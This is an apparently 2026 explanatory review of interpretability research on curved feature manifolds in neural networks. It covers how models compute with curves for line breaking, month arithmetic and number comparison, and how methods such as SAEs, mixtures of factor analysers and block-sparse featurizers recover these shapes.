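Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA. The averages form a twisting curve within six directions that capture 95% of the variance. They also trained a 10-million-feature relative of the sparse autoencoder, and ten of its features closely reconstruct the curve. Each of the ten responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and most counts activate two of them. Versions with different numbers of features divided the curve in similar places, possibly because the curve has a fixed end at the start of the line. Features on a circle of months may be less stable, because a circle has no end.

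Deleting the six dimensions made predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break. In the aluminum example, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. Doing this in the six dimensions alone was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

### Rotating one curve against another

The model stores the line width on a second curve, at the tokens for earlier line breaks. To detect that a line is nearly full, it has to compare the two. An attention head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and an earlier token's activation by another, and the dot product of the results determines how much weight the earlier token gets.

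A circle shows how this can work. Suppose that count *i* lies at an angle of 2*i* degrees and width *k* at 2*k* degrees. If the head rotates the count by 10 degrees, the dot product is

cos(2(i + 5 − k)°)

which is highest when i = k − 5. For a width of 50 the peak is at 45 characters, and for a width of 80 the same rotation puts it at 75. If the model stored both numbers as lengths along a line, the dot product would be proportional to *i* × *k*. It would keep rising with the count and never peak near the end of the line.

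On a plain circle this peak is very broad, but the real curve's extra dimensions can make it sharper. The curve also keeps all the activations at similar lengths, whereas 150 counts spaced far enough apart to distinguish on a straight line would need a huge range of lengths.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads whose weights line up the two curves in this way, at a small offset, while the weights of a randomly chosen head in the same layer did not. A single aligning head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model adds the outputs of several with different offsets. This is the study's best evidence that the curve itself matters, because the operation depends on the curve's shape.

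The final decision, whether to break the line, is simpler. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate curvature, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, the boundary calculated from average activations had an AUC of 0.91, meaning a random line break scored higher than a random other token 91% of the time.

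The researchers also used their account to find inputs that disrupt the count. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to source code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example shifted these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The few with a large effect were mostly code symbols or delimiters, and many of these also shifted the heads' attention.

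Gurnee and colleagues warn that the geometric approach is "expensive in researcher time and potentially limited in scope". It is straightforward for known continuous variables but difficult for concepts that are hard to quantify. They first tried using probes and interventions without learned features, which failed because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For the parts of the task that depend on meaning, such as choosing the next word, they relied on features alone.

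### Training a model on the shape alone

If a model computes with a curve, making the curve more regular might improve the model's answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026). They trained a small set of added weights to move the activations towards an ideal shape, without using the correct outputs in training.

| | Original model | Trained on shape | Trained on answers |
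|---|---|---|---|
| Line breaks: average error in characters | 13.5 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| Months: correct answers | 36.3% | 73.3% | 71.9% |

For the questions about months, the target shapes were the circles used in ordinary addition. The starting score was low because the questions were hard, with steps of up to 95 months.

These gains suggest that the shapes are closely tied to the calculation, but cleaner shapes don't fully explain the gains. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved circles back into the original model, its accuracy on months rose to just 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the activations had changed most recovered most of the improvement. So the training had also changed something outside the circles that was necessary for the better answers.

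### Comparing numbers along a line

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found a task that doesn't need the curve. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, for the larger of two two-digit numbers. They collected activations for 2,000 ordered pairs, made up of 1,000 random pairs and their reversals. The numbers lie on a visible curve in layer 13, but the comparison works as follows:

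1. At the first number's token, the model stores the number's size along a single direction.
2. An attention head in layer 14 copies this size to the second number's token, where it lies along a direction v₁.
3. The second number's size lies along a nearly perpendicular direction v₂, so the two add up to f₁(y₁)v₁ + f₂(y₂)v₂, where the functions f₁ and f₂ rise with the numbers y₁ and y₂.
4. Six neurons in layer 14 respond to particular ranges of the two numbers, and some of them compare the numbers within those ranges.
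5. Six neurons in layer 15 combine the results into a comparison that works over the whole range, which the model records along one direction.

The researchers tested the first step by running the model on 60 and 10, then on 3 and 10, and copying the size of the first number from the first run into the second along the single direction. The model then answered 3. The copied size changed which position the model treated as larger, but the model still read the answer from the prompt. Such swaps had the predicted effect in 94% of new cases. Later swaps in the plane of v₁ and v₂ worked much less well when the 12 neurons were held fixed.

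Given three numbers, the model again uses single directions. At the second and third numbers, it records whether that number is the largest so far, and an attention head at the end combines these records.

These experiments show that single directions are enough to change the answer, but Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that the model needs them, since it may be able to reach the same result in other ways. They found some of the directions by training them until swaps worked, which can produce a direction that the model doesn't normally use. With 16 training examples, for instance, one direction worked on all of them but on only 69% of new cases, so they used 128. The account is more convincing because the researchers identified the attention head and the neurons separately.

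This is consistent with the work on line breaks, where the last step also compares two sizes stored in nearly perpendicular subspaces and needs only a flat boundary. The curve is useful earlier, when an attention head has to respond most strongly at a particular difference.

### Order and identity

A model may also use different parts of one curve for different purposes. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, studied this in a small network with one attention layer. The network reads a sequence of numbers, each between 1 and 1,000, and after each one outputs the largest so far.

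A network that only has to compare numbers needs just one dimension. It can place them along a ray from the origin, with larger numbers farther out. Attention scores are dot products, so the largest number always scores highest. To output which number that is, the network needs at least one more dimension. It scores each possible answer by a dot product with the activation, and moving along a ray multiplies all these scores by the same factor, so the same answer would score highest for every number on the ray.

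The trained network's activations for numbers lie on a curve. Position along the curve's main direction accounts for 70% of the variance and rises almost steadily with the number, while the remaining directions contain a curved pattern. To test these two parts separately, the researchers replaced one part of a number's activation with the same part from a larger number. Suppose 300 is the largest number the network has seen, the replacement comes from 700, and a 500 appears later. Replacing only the main direction should make the network keep answering 300 after the 500 appears, while replacing only the rest should make it answer 700 until the 500 appears.

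Replacing the main direction changed the order at 40% of positions and the identity at under 1%. Replacing the rest changed the identity at 92% and the order at under 3%. The 40% is low partly because the network's attention separates two numbers less sharply when they are close.

A standard linear probe in the same experiment predicted the numbers with an R² of 0.981, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.216 with the direction that controls order. A very accurate probe can therefore be poorly aligned with the direction the network uses.

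Hindupur, Fel and Ba call this a "clay-like" view of manifolds, because a computation can flatten the curve onto a line and use the rest separately. They contrast it with a "crystal-like" view, in which interventions must preserve the whole shape. However, their network is far simpler than a language model, and even its second task doesn't require curvature, because a straight line that misses the origin would also let the network tell the numbers apart.

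### Steering along the curve

Steering means changing an activation to change the model's output in a chosen way. The usual method adds a fixed vector, which moves the activation in a straight line. When the activations for weekdays form a circle, that line cuts through the inside of the circle, away from the activations that real inputs produce.

Wurgaft and colleagues compared straight paths with paths along a fitted curve in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer, drew a smooth curve through the averages, and moved from one answer to another in small steps. Along the curve, the most likely answer changed in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and then Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between answers that aren't neighbours. The table gives the average distance between the model's output probabilities and a curve fitted to its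 normal outputs, so lower numbers mean more natural outputs.

| Answers | Straight path | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight path. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24 for a straight path.

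The approach also worked on a surface. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to a 5-by-5 grid and gave a language model a long random walk through it. Steering along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the row and left the column almost unchanged. In a network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, steering along the curve moved the car smoothly, while steering along a straight path produced blurred images and sudden jumps. Bhalla and colleagues report similarly smooth changes from steering language models between colours and between temperatures.

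These results are good evidence that straight paths can pass through activations the model doesn't handle normally, but weaker evidence that the model calculates with the curve. The curve passes through averages of normal activations for each answer, so we would expect normal outputs near those points. Layer 28 also comes after the layers where Feucht and colleagues found the same model doing the arithmetic, so steering there changes an answer the model has mostly worked out already. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they steered only outputs and leave intermediate steps of a calculation to future work.

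*The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from Goodfire, the interpretability company behind this research, goes further and calls geometric structures "the data structures of neural networks". The number-comparison results count against a strong reading of this claim, because a precise description of the number curve would not have shown that the model compares numbers using single directions.

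### Changing one belief without another

Following a curve can also help separate two quantities that change together along a straight path. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. The researchers call the mean and spread implied by these predictions the model's beliefs. The activations traced one curve when the mean varied with the spread held at 100, and another when the spread varied with the mean held at 500.

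They then tried to move the mean of the predictions from 300 to 500 while keeping the spread at 100. Moving the activations in a straight line towards those for a mean of 700 made the predictions much too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. Moving the activations along the curve kept the spread much closer to 100.

A wide spread can be natural for this model. When the mean of the list switched from 300 to 700 partway through, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Following the curve has the advantage of changing only the mean. Changing both at once would require more than the two curves, because Sarfati and colleagues found that adding them does not reproduce the activations for every combination of mean and spread.

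### When the shape matters

The strongest evidence that models compute with curves comes from tasks that a single direction handles badly. Line breaking needs a response that peaks when two values nearly match. Modular addition needs values that wrap around, and when Mackey and colleagues removed the curved part of the activations in a small network they had trained, its accuracy on the task fell to chance. Llama also uses circles for ordinary addition, though they are different from the ones for months and weekdays. A line is enough for deciding which of two numbers is larger.

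Following the curve can also help with steering, when someone wants an intermediate value or wants to change one quantity without changing another. In all these studies, the values had a known order or position, so the researchers could choose the points and fit a curve through them. Wurgaft and colleagues say that refusal, sycophancy and persuasion still need testing, but nobody has an equivalent list of values for those concepts.

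## Can feature manifolds be found without knowing what to look for?

To fit a curve through labelled values, researchers must already have a concept in mind. Some newer methods need labels but no guess about the manifold's shape, and others need only the activations. But with less guidance, it is harder to tell whether the output reflects the model or the method.

### Choosing from a list of shapes

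Supervised multidimensional scaling (SMDS) needs the most guidance, because the user supplies both the labels and a list of candidate shapes. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, define each shape by a formula for the distance between two labels. Suppose the labels are dates, written as fractions of a year, and δ is the difference between two of them. On a line, the distance is δ. On a circle, it is

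2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ))

The circle puts 1 January and 1 July 2 apart and 31 December almost on top of 1 January, whereas the line puts 31 December and 1 January at opposite ends. SMDS then looks for a linear projection *W* of the activations that reproduces the chosen distances dᵢⱼ, by minimising

Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − dᵢⱼ²)²

A projection from thousands of dimensions could fit almost any shape, so Tiblias and colleagues score each shape on examples they left out of the fitting. When they shuffled the labels, the scores were poor, as they should be.

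Across three families of language models, dates mostly fitted a circle best. Durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, but this may be because the durations in the prompts were spaced that way too. The shape also depended on the question. When the prompt asked who was born in spring instead of who was born first, the activations at the end of the prompt formed clusters. To test whether the models relied on the dimensions that SMDS had found, the researchers added noise to them. This lowered accuracy even when there were only two such dimensions, while the same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

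The scores for different shapes are often close. For the locations of cities in Llama 3.2 3B, a sphere had an error of 0.102 and the next-best shape had an error of 0.120. SMDS can only choose from the shapes it is given, and Tiblias and colleagues describe it as a way of testing hypotheses, not of discovering new shapes.

### Learning the shape from labels

The Manifold Probe, which Modell (2026) introduced in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, needs labels but no list of shapes. An ordinary linear probe predicts the concept's value *z*, such as a year, from the activation *x*. The Manifold Probe looks for any smooth function *f* of the year that a linear readout can predict, by minimising

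Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)²

plus penalties on large weights and on functions that bend sharply. The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise f = 0 would give a perfect score. The probe then finds the next most predictable function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Finally, it uses regression to find the direction *u* in which the activation moves as each function changes. The estimated manifold is

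φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

If the months lay on a flat circle, the first two functions would be a cosine and a sine wave that repeat once a year.

The other concepts in a text average out as noise if they are independent of the concept under study, which is doubtful for some concepts. For example, songs from the 1950s and the 2010s differ in genre as well as date, so a curve fitted to release dates may partly encode genre.

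Modell applied the probe to layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books and the coordinates of 17,381 places in the United States. The most predictable function of time was almost exactly the year itself, which earlier work had found to be linearly encoded. The model also encoded other functions. After a rotation to make them easier to read, five functions of time roughly separated the decades, and many of the 32 functions of location picked out individual states.

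To test whether the model uses the curve of dates, Modell added points from it to the activations for 1,400 works and asked the model when each came out. This made the model more likely to answer within two years of the target date. The effect was largest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and had disappeared by layer 20. The test compared the results with the unaltered model, so it doesn't show that the curve works better than a single straight direction would.

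For large models, the probe may need tens of thousands of labelled examples, though applying PCA to the activations beforehand reduces that number. According to Modell, Yocum and colleagues (2025), the researchers who studied line breaks used a simpler method, dividing the concept's range into bins and training a linear classifier for each bin. This method also requires a label for every example.

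### Capture, shattering and dilution

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels, so they could in principle reveal manifolds that nobody was looking for. If an SAE reconstructs the activations accurately, its output must preserve their geometry. Bhalla and colleagues asked how the SAE divides a manifold among its dictionary entries, and distinguished three possibilities:

- In capture, a small, fixed group of entries is active at every point of the manifold, and their strengths serve as coordinates. The group has no more entries than the flat space around the manifold has dimensions.
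- In shattering, each entry covers its own stretch of the manifold, and few entries are active at any one point.
- In dilution, several entries are active at each point and the set changes gradually along the manifold, so that many overlapping entries do the work of a few.

They proved that capture follows from good reconstruction under certain conditions. Let *k* be the dimension of the flat space that contains the manifold, and let μ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two entries. If some *k* entries span exactly that flat space and

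μ < 1/(2k − 1)

then an ideal sparse decoder with reconstruction error λ captures the manifold with an error proportional to λ. For a circle, *k* is 2, so any two entries must be at least about 71 degrees apart. An SAE that covers the circle with twelve entries 30 degrees apart breaks this condition, since neighbouring entries have a similarity of 0.87.

The ideal decoder can also use negative strengths, which a standard SAE cannot. With positive strengths alone, two entries can represent only points in the wedge between them, so a circle centred on the origin needs at least three entries. The theorem therefore describes when capture is possible, but gives little reason to expect a standard SAE to achieve it.

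Some SAEs work more like a manifold-learning algorithm. Their dictionary entries are points in activation space, called landmarks, and they represent each activation as a weighted average of these. With a single manifold, enough landmarks along it reveal its shape. Bhalla and colleagues proved that this approach can't recover separate manifolds once a model adds them together. In the earlier example, a weekday circle and a month circle add up to a torus. A landmark near real activations includes a contribution from each circle, so if both have radius 1, it lies about 1 away from the weekday circle. Covering the circles separately with 12 landmarks each would take 24, but covering the torus as finely takes 144. Ordinary SAEs avoid this problem because they add up directions, which lets researchers separate one circle's contribution from the other's.

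### What SAEs do with known manifolds

To see which of the three cases occurs, Bhalla and colleagues first generated data from 48 known manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. The manifolds were six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, discs and line segments, and each data point was the sum of points from four of the 48. SAEs with 512 entries came closest to capturing the manifolds when about four entries could be active at once. With fewer active entries they shattered the manifolds, and with more they diluted them. Nobody knows how many concepts are active in a real text, so researchers can't know in advance how many active entries to allow.

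They then trained SAEs of five standard designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 entries each. For concepts such as colour, temperature, age and year, they used labelled examples to choose the most useful entries and measured how much of each concept's manifold those entries could reconstruct. Averaged over concepts and designs, the score kept rising well after the number of chosen entries exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. The researchers conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

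On the curve of years, for example, some entries were each active for years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post about the same research, gives the labels of two entries on the temperature curve, "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Both labels are reasonable, but someone who read only one would have no reason to suspect a continuous scale.

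Individual entries matched poorly between different SAEs, but the SAEs' outputs on points from the same manifold were closely aligned. This suggests that the manifold is more stable than the entries that cover it. Peng and colleagues found that most SAE directions recur in larger SAEs, which suggests that individual entries are more stable than this result implies, but they used different models and a different measure of agreement.

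### Grouping entries that are active together

If an SAE scatters a manifold over many entries, researchers have to work out which entries belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped entries that point in similar directions, but this can fail in both of the simple cases. Entries that capture a circle, such as *u* and *v* in the earlier example, can be perpendicular. Entries that shatter a circle point in similar directions only if they cover neighbouring stretches, and those on opposite sides point in opposite directions. A chain of neighbours can still link the whole circle, which may be how Engels and colleagues found weekdays and months, but one large gap would break the chain.

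Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which entries are active at the same time, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. For each activation, let sᵢ be 1 if entry *i* is active and −1 if it is not. The model makes the probability of a pattern of activity proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The numbers hᵢ account for how often each entry is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two entries tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. With only two entries and both *h* values at zero, a coupling of 0.5 means that the entries are both active or both inactive 73% of the time, and a coupling of −0.5 lowers this to 27%.

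The coupling between two entries is zero when they are independent given the states of all the others, which is an advantage over correlation. Entries for "snow" and "January" might often be active together only because both accompany an entry for winter. They would be highly correlated, but their coupling could be close to zero.

Couplings within a group are mostly positive in capture, mostly negative in shattering, and mixed in dilution. The method therefore groups entries by coupling strength, regardless of sign, and uses PCA to check that each group's activity has few dimensions. A dictionary of 32,768 entries has about 537 million pairs.

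Bhalla and colleagues applied the method to one of the Llama SAEs, and it recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without using labels. It also found a shape they hadn't known about, which encodes how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text. They had steered the model along several of the known shapes but report no such test for the new one.

The evidence that the Ising model is the right tool is still limited. Bhalla and colleagues compared it with other measures using nine entries, three each for colours, days and temperature, which they had selected with the help of labels. Similarity of direction and plain correlation failed to separate the three concepts, but a much simpler statistic, the probability that one entry is active when another is, worked about as well as the Ising couplings. The results on Llama are a handful of examples, so they don't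 show how often a group corresponds to a real shape.

Most of the researchers behind this work and the block-sparse featurizers described below work at Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting and adjusting models, so outside tests are especially useful. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) report little success recovering manifolds from SAEs of vision models with correlations and Ising-style couplings. On artificial data, they measured the share of each feature's variance that the matching SAE entry or group recovered. It was 0.36 for single entries and 0.65 for their best grouping method. When different concepts tended to occur together, the best method's share fell to 0.59, and another grouping method's fell from 0.60 to 0.41. Such methods can mistake two concepts that often appear together for parts of one.

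Bhalla and colleagues themselves call grouping after training "a workaround, not a solution", because entries that respond to several things blur the pattern of activity. In the company's post, the researchers say they don't consider the method the most efficient approach and are working on purpose-built designs.

### Dividing activation space into regions

Another option is to replace single directions with larger units before training. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), an older statistical method that divides activation space into regions. Each region *k* has a centre μₖ and a few directions, the columns of Wₖ, along which activations there vary:

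x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

Training adjusts the regions to make the real activations as probable as possible. Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with 1,000 to 32,000 regions, each with ten directions, on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Some regions covered a broad theme, such as types of film, and others covered a single word, such as "National", in different contexts.

Several flat regions can cover a curved manifold, much as charts do, but the method doesn't join them up. Of 670 regions examined, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% shared it with all three. Neighbouring regions for happiness, surprise and similar feelings together formed an area for emotions.

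The table gives the accuracy of MFA and SAEs on a benchmark that tests whether a method can isolate one piece of information and alter it to change the model's answer.

| Model | Information | SAE | MFA | Best supervised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 71.7% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Language | 58.9% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Country | 56.1% | 60.0% | 67.7% |
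| Gemma 2 2B | Position of the correct choice | 64.9% | 80.2% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 70.6% | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language | 56.8% | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Country | 57.6% | 62.8% | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Position of the correct choice | 65.6% | 70.5% | 91.7% |

MFA beats SAEs in every row of the benchmark results. But the researchers used labelled examples to select the relevant parts for both methods, so the benchmark measures how good those parts are, not whether they could be found without labels. In a separate steering test, moving activations towards the centres of regions generally worked better than adding SAE directions, but telling the model in the prompt what to write about worked better than either.

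Shafran and colleagues also judged 96% of an average MFA decomposition, measured by size, to be interpretable, compared with 29% for SAEs. The comparison is somewhat uneven. An MFA decomposition has only two parts, a centre and an offset, and they checked the offset by looking at neighbouring examples. For SAEs, they checked whether an existing description of each active entry fitted the text.

MFA also treats each activation as coming from a single region, although activations that combine several concepts are closer to sums. Landmarks have the same problem. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested MFA on artificial sums of manifolds and found that it recovered only 38% of each manifold's variance. It recovered 88% when they added the regions' contributions instead of averaging them.

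### Blocks of directions

Fel and colleagues' own method, the block-sparse featurizer (BSF), keeps the sum that an SAE uses but groups the directions into blocks from the start. If D₉ holds the directions of block *g* and z₉ the coordinates within it, the reconstruction is

Σ z₉D₉, summed over the active blocks *g*

The featurizer keeps the few blocks with the largest ‖z₉‖ and sets the others to zero. Coordinates in an active block can take any value, positive or negative, so a block of two directions can represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Each day has coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), which have length 1, so the same block is active for every day. The length measures how strongly the concept is present, and the position gives its value.

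Grouping also makes the description shorter. Specifying which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 78 bits. If each block had three directions, specifying the 30 active directions individually out of 3,000 would take about 239 bits. Fel and colleagues counted every part of the description and found that blocks of two to four directions described the activations of the vision model DINOv3 in the fewest bits. When they allowed each block 16 directions, blocks used about three on average.

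On their artificial data, three versions of the BSF recovered 93% to 97% of each manifold's variance, compared with about 53% for an SAE. The test favoured the BSF, because the researchers built the data as a sum of low-dimensional manifolds, which is what a BSF assumes. In the independent test by Jerpelea and Ananthram, a BSF recovered 77%, compared with 65% for an SAE with grouping, and the BSF's score didn't fall when concepts tended to occur together.

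The clearest result on a real network comes from the curve detectors in InceptionV1, where a single BSF block covers every orientation, while each neuron or SAE entry covers only a narrow range. As a curve rotates through 360 degrees, the block's activation traces a loop with ripples. Waves that repeat once, twice and three times per rotation account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The wave that repeats twice is the same for a curve and its 180-degree rotation, which explains why some of the neurons respond to both.

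In DINOv3, Fel and colleagues also found shapes for lighting and shadow that apply across different objects. They checked one by rendering twelve 3D models with the sun in different positions, and found that the block's strength followed the brightness of the scene.

A block is a small flat space, though, and the activations inside it may lie on a curve or fill a solid cloud. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe most of the activations in a block as dense, connected clouds. The finding that most visual concepts have two to four dimensions is therefore evidence against single directions, but not for curved surfaces in particular. The real networks in these tests all process or generate images, and the researchers expect other kinds of model may need other designs.

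### Concepts that split across blocks

BSFs can also split a concept across blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten BSFs on the same artificial data, changing only the random start. Every feature ended up in a single block in at least one run, but in other runs some features split, nearly always into two blocks that covered perpendicular parts of the same shape. Changing the number of blocks didn't prevent this. The researchers reduced the splitting by making overlapping blocks compete, which raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

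They also found the opposite problem. With three directions in every block, up to three unrelated one-dimensional features could share a block. Mixing blocks of different sizes should have solved this, but training failed to match features to blocks of the right size under all four selection rules they tried. In real vision models, most of the features they tested were split across blocks, so they had to remove several blocks at once to see an effect. BSFs therefore still have a milder form of the grouping problem they were meant to avoid.

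Chang and Krutsylo (2026) reduced the problem in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* by bringing labels back. They used outlines of labelled objects to set up the blocks and added training terms that reward a block for responding to its object. They then showed AI reviewers the image patches that activated each block most strongly and asked whether the patches had something specific in common. The average score was 93.4%, compared with 67.9% for a BSF trained with the same rewards but without that set-up. Some of the benefit carried over to objects without labels, for which a single block detected 66.1% of the images containing the object, compared with 59.2% for the other BSF, at similar false-alarm rates.

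### What still needs a person

Once someone has chosen a model, a layer and a dictionary size, software can produce candidate groups, regions or blocks from unlabelled activations. Language models can also describe these candidates. Shafran and colleagues had GPT-5-mini name the theme of each region and checked a sample of its answers against those of graduate students.

The next step, finding out what varies within a group, is harder to automate. The coordinates inside a block are arbitrary, because rotating them gives an equally good description. Fel and colleagues use PCA to put the directions of greatest variation first, but a principal component may not match any property a person would name. To identify what varied in InceptionV1, they needed images of curves at known angles, and for the lighting block they needed scenes with a movable sun. In both cases someone had to suspect the right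 variable and create inputs that changed it.

Researchers also have to alter the activations to see whether the model uses the shape, and then work out how. Goodfire says it is developing AI research agents to study how models compute with these shapes. The line-break study warned about how much researcher time this work takes, and that warning still applies to any candidate shape the agents can't handle. A single BSF for DINOv3 can produce 32,000 candidates.
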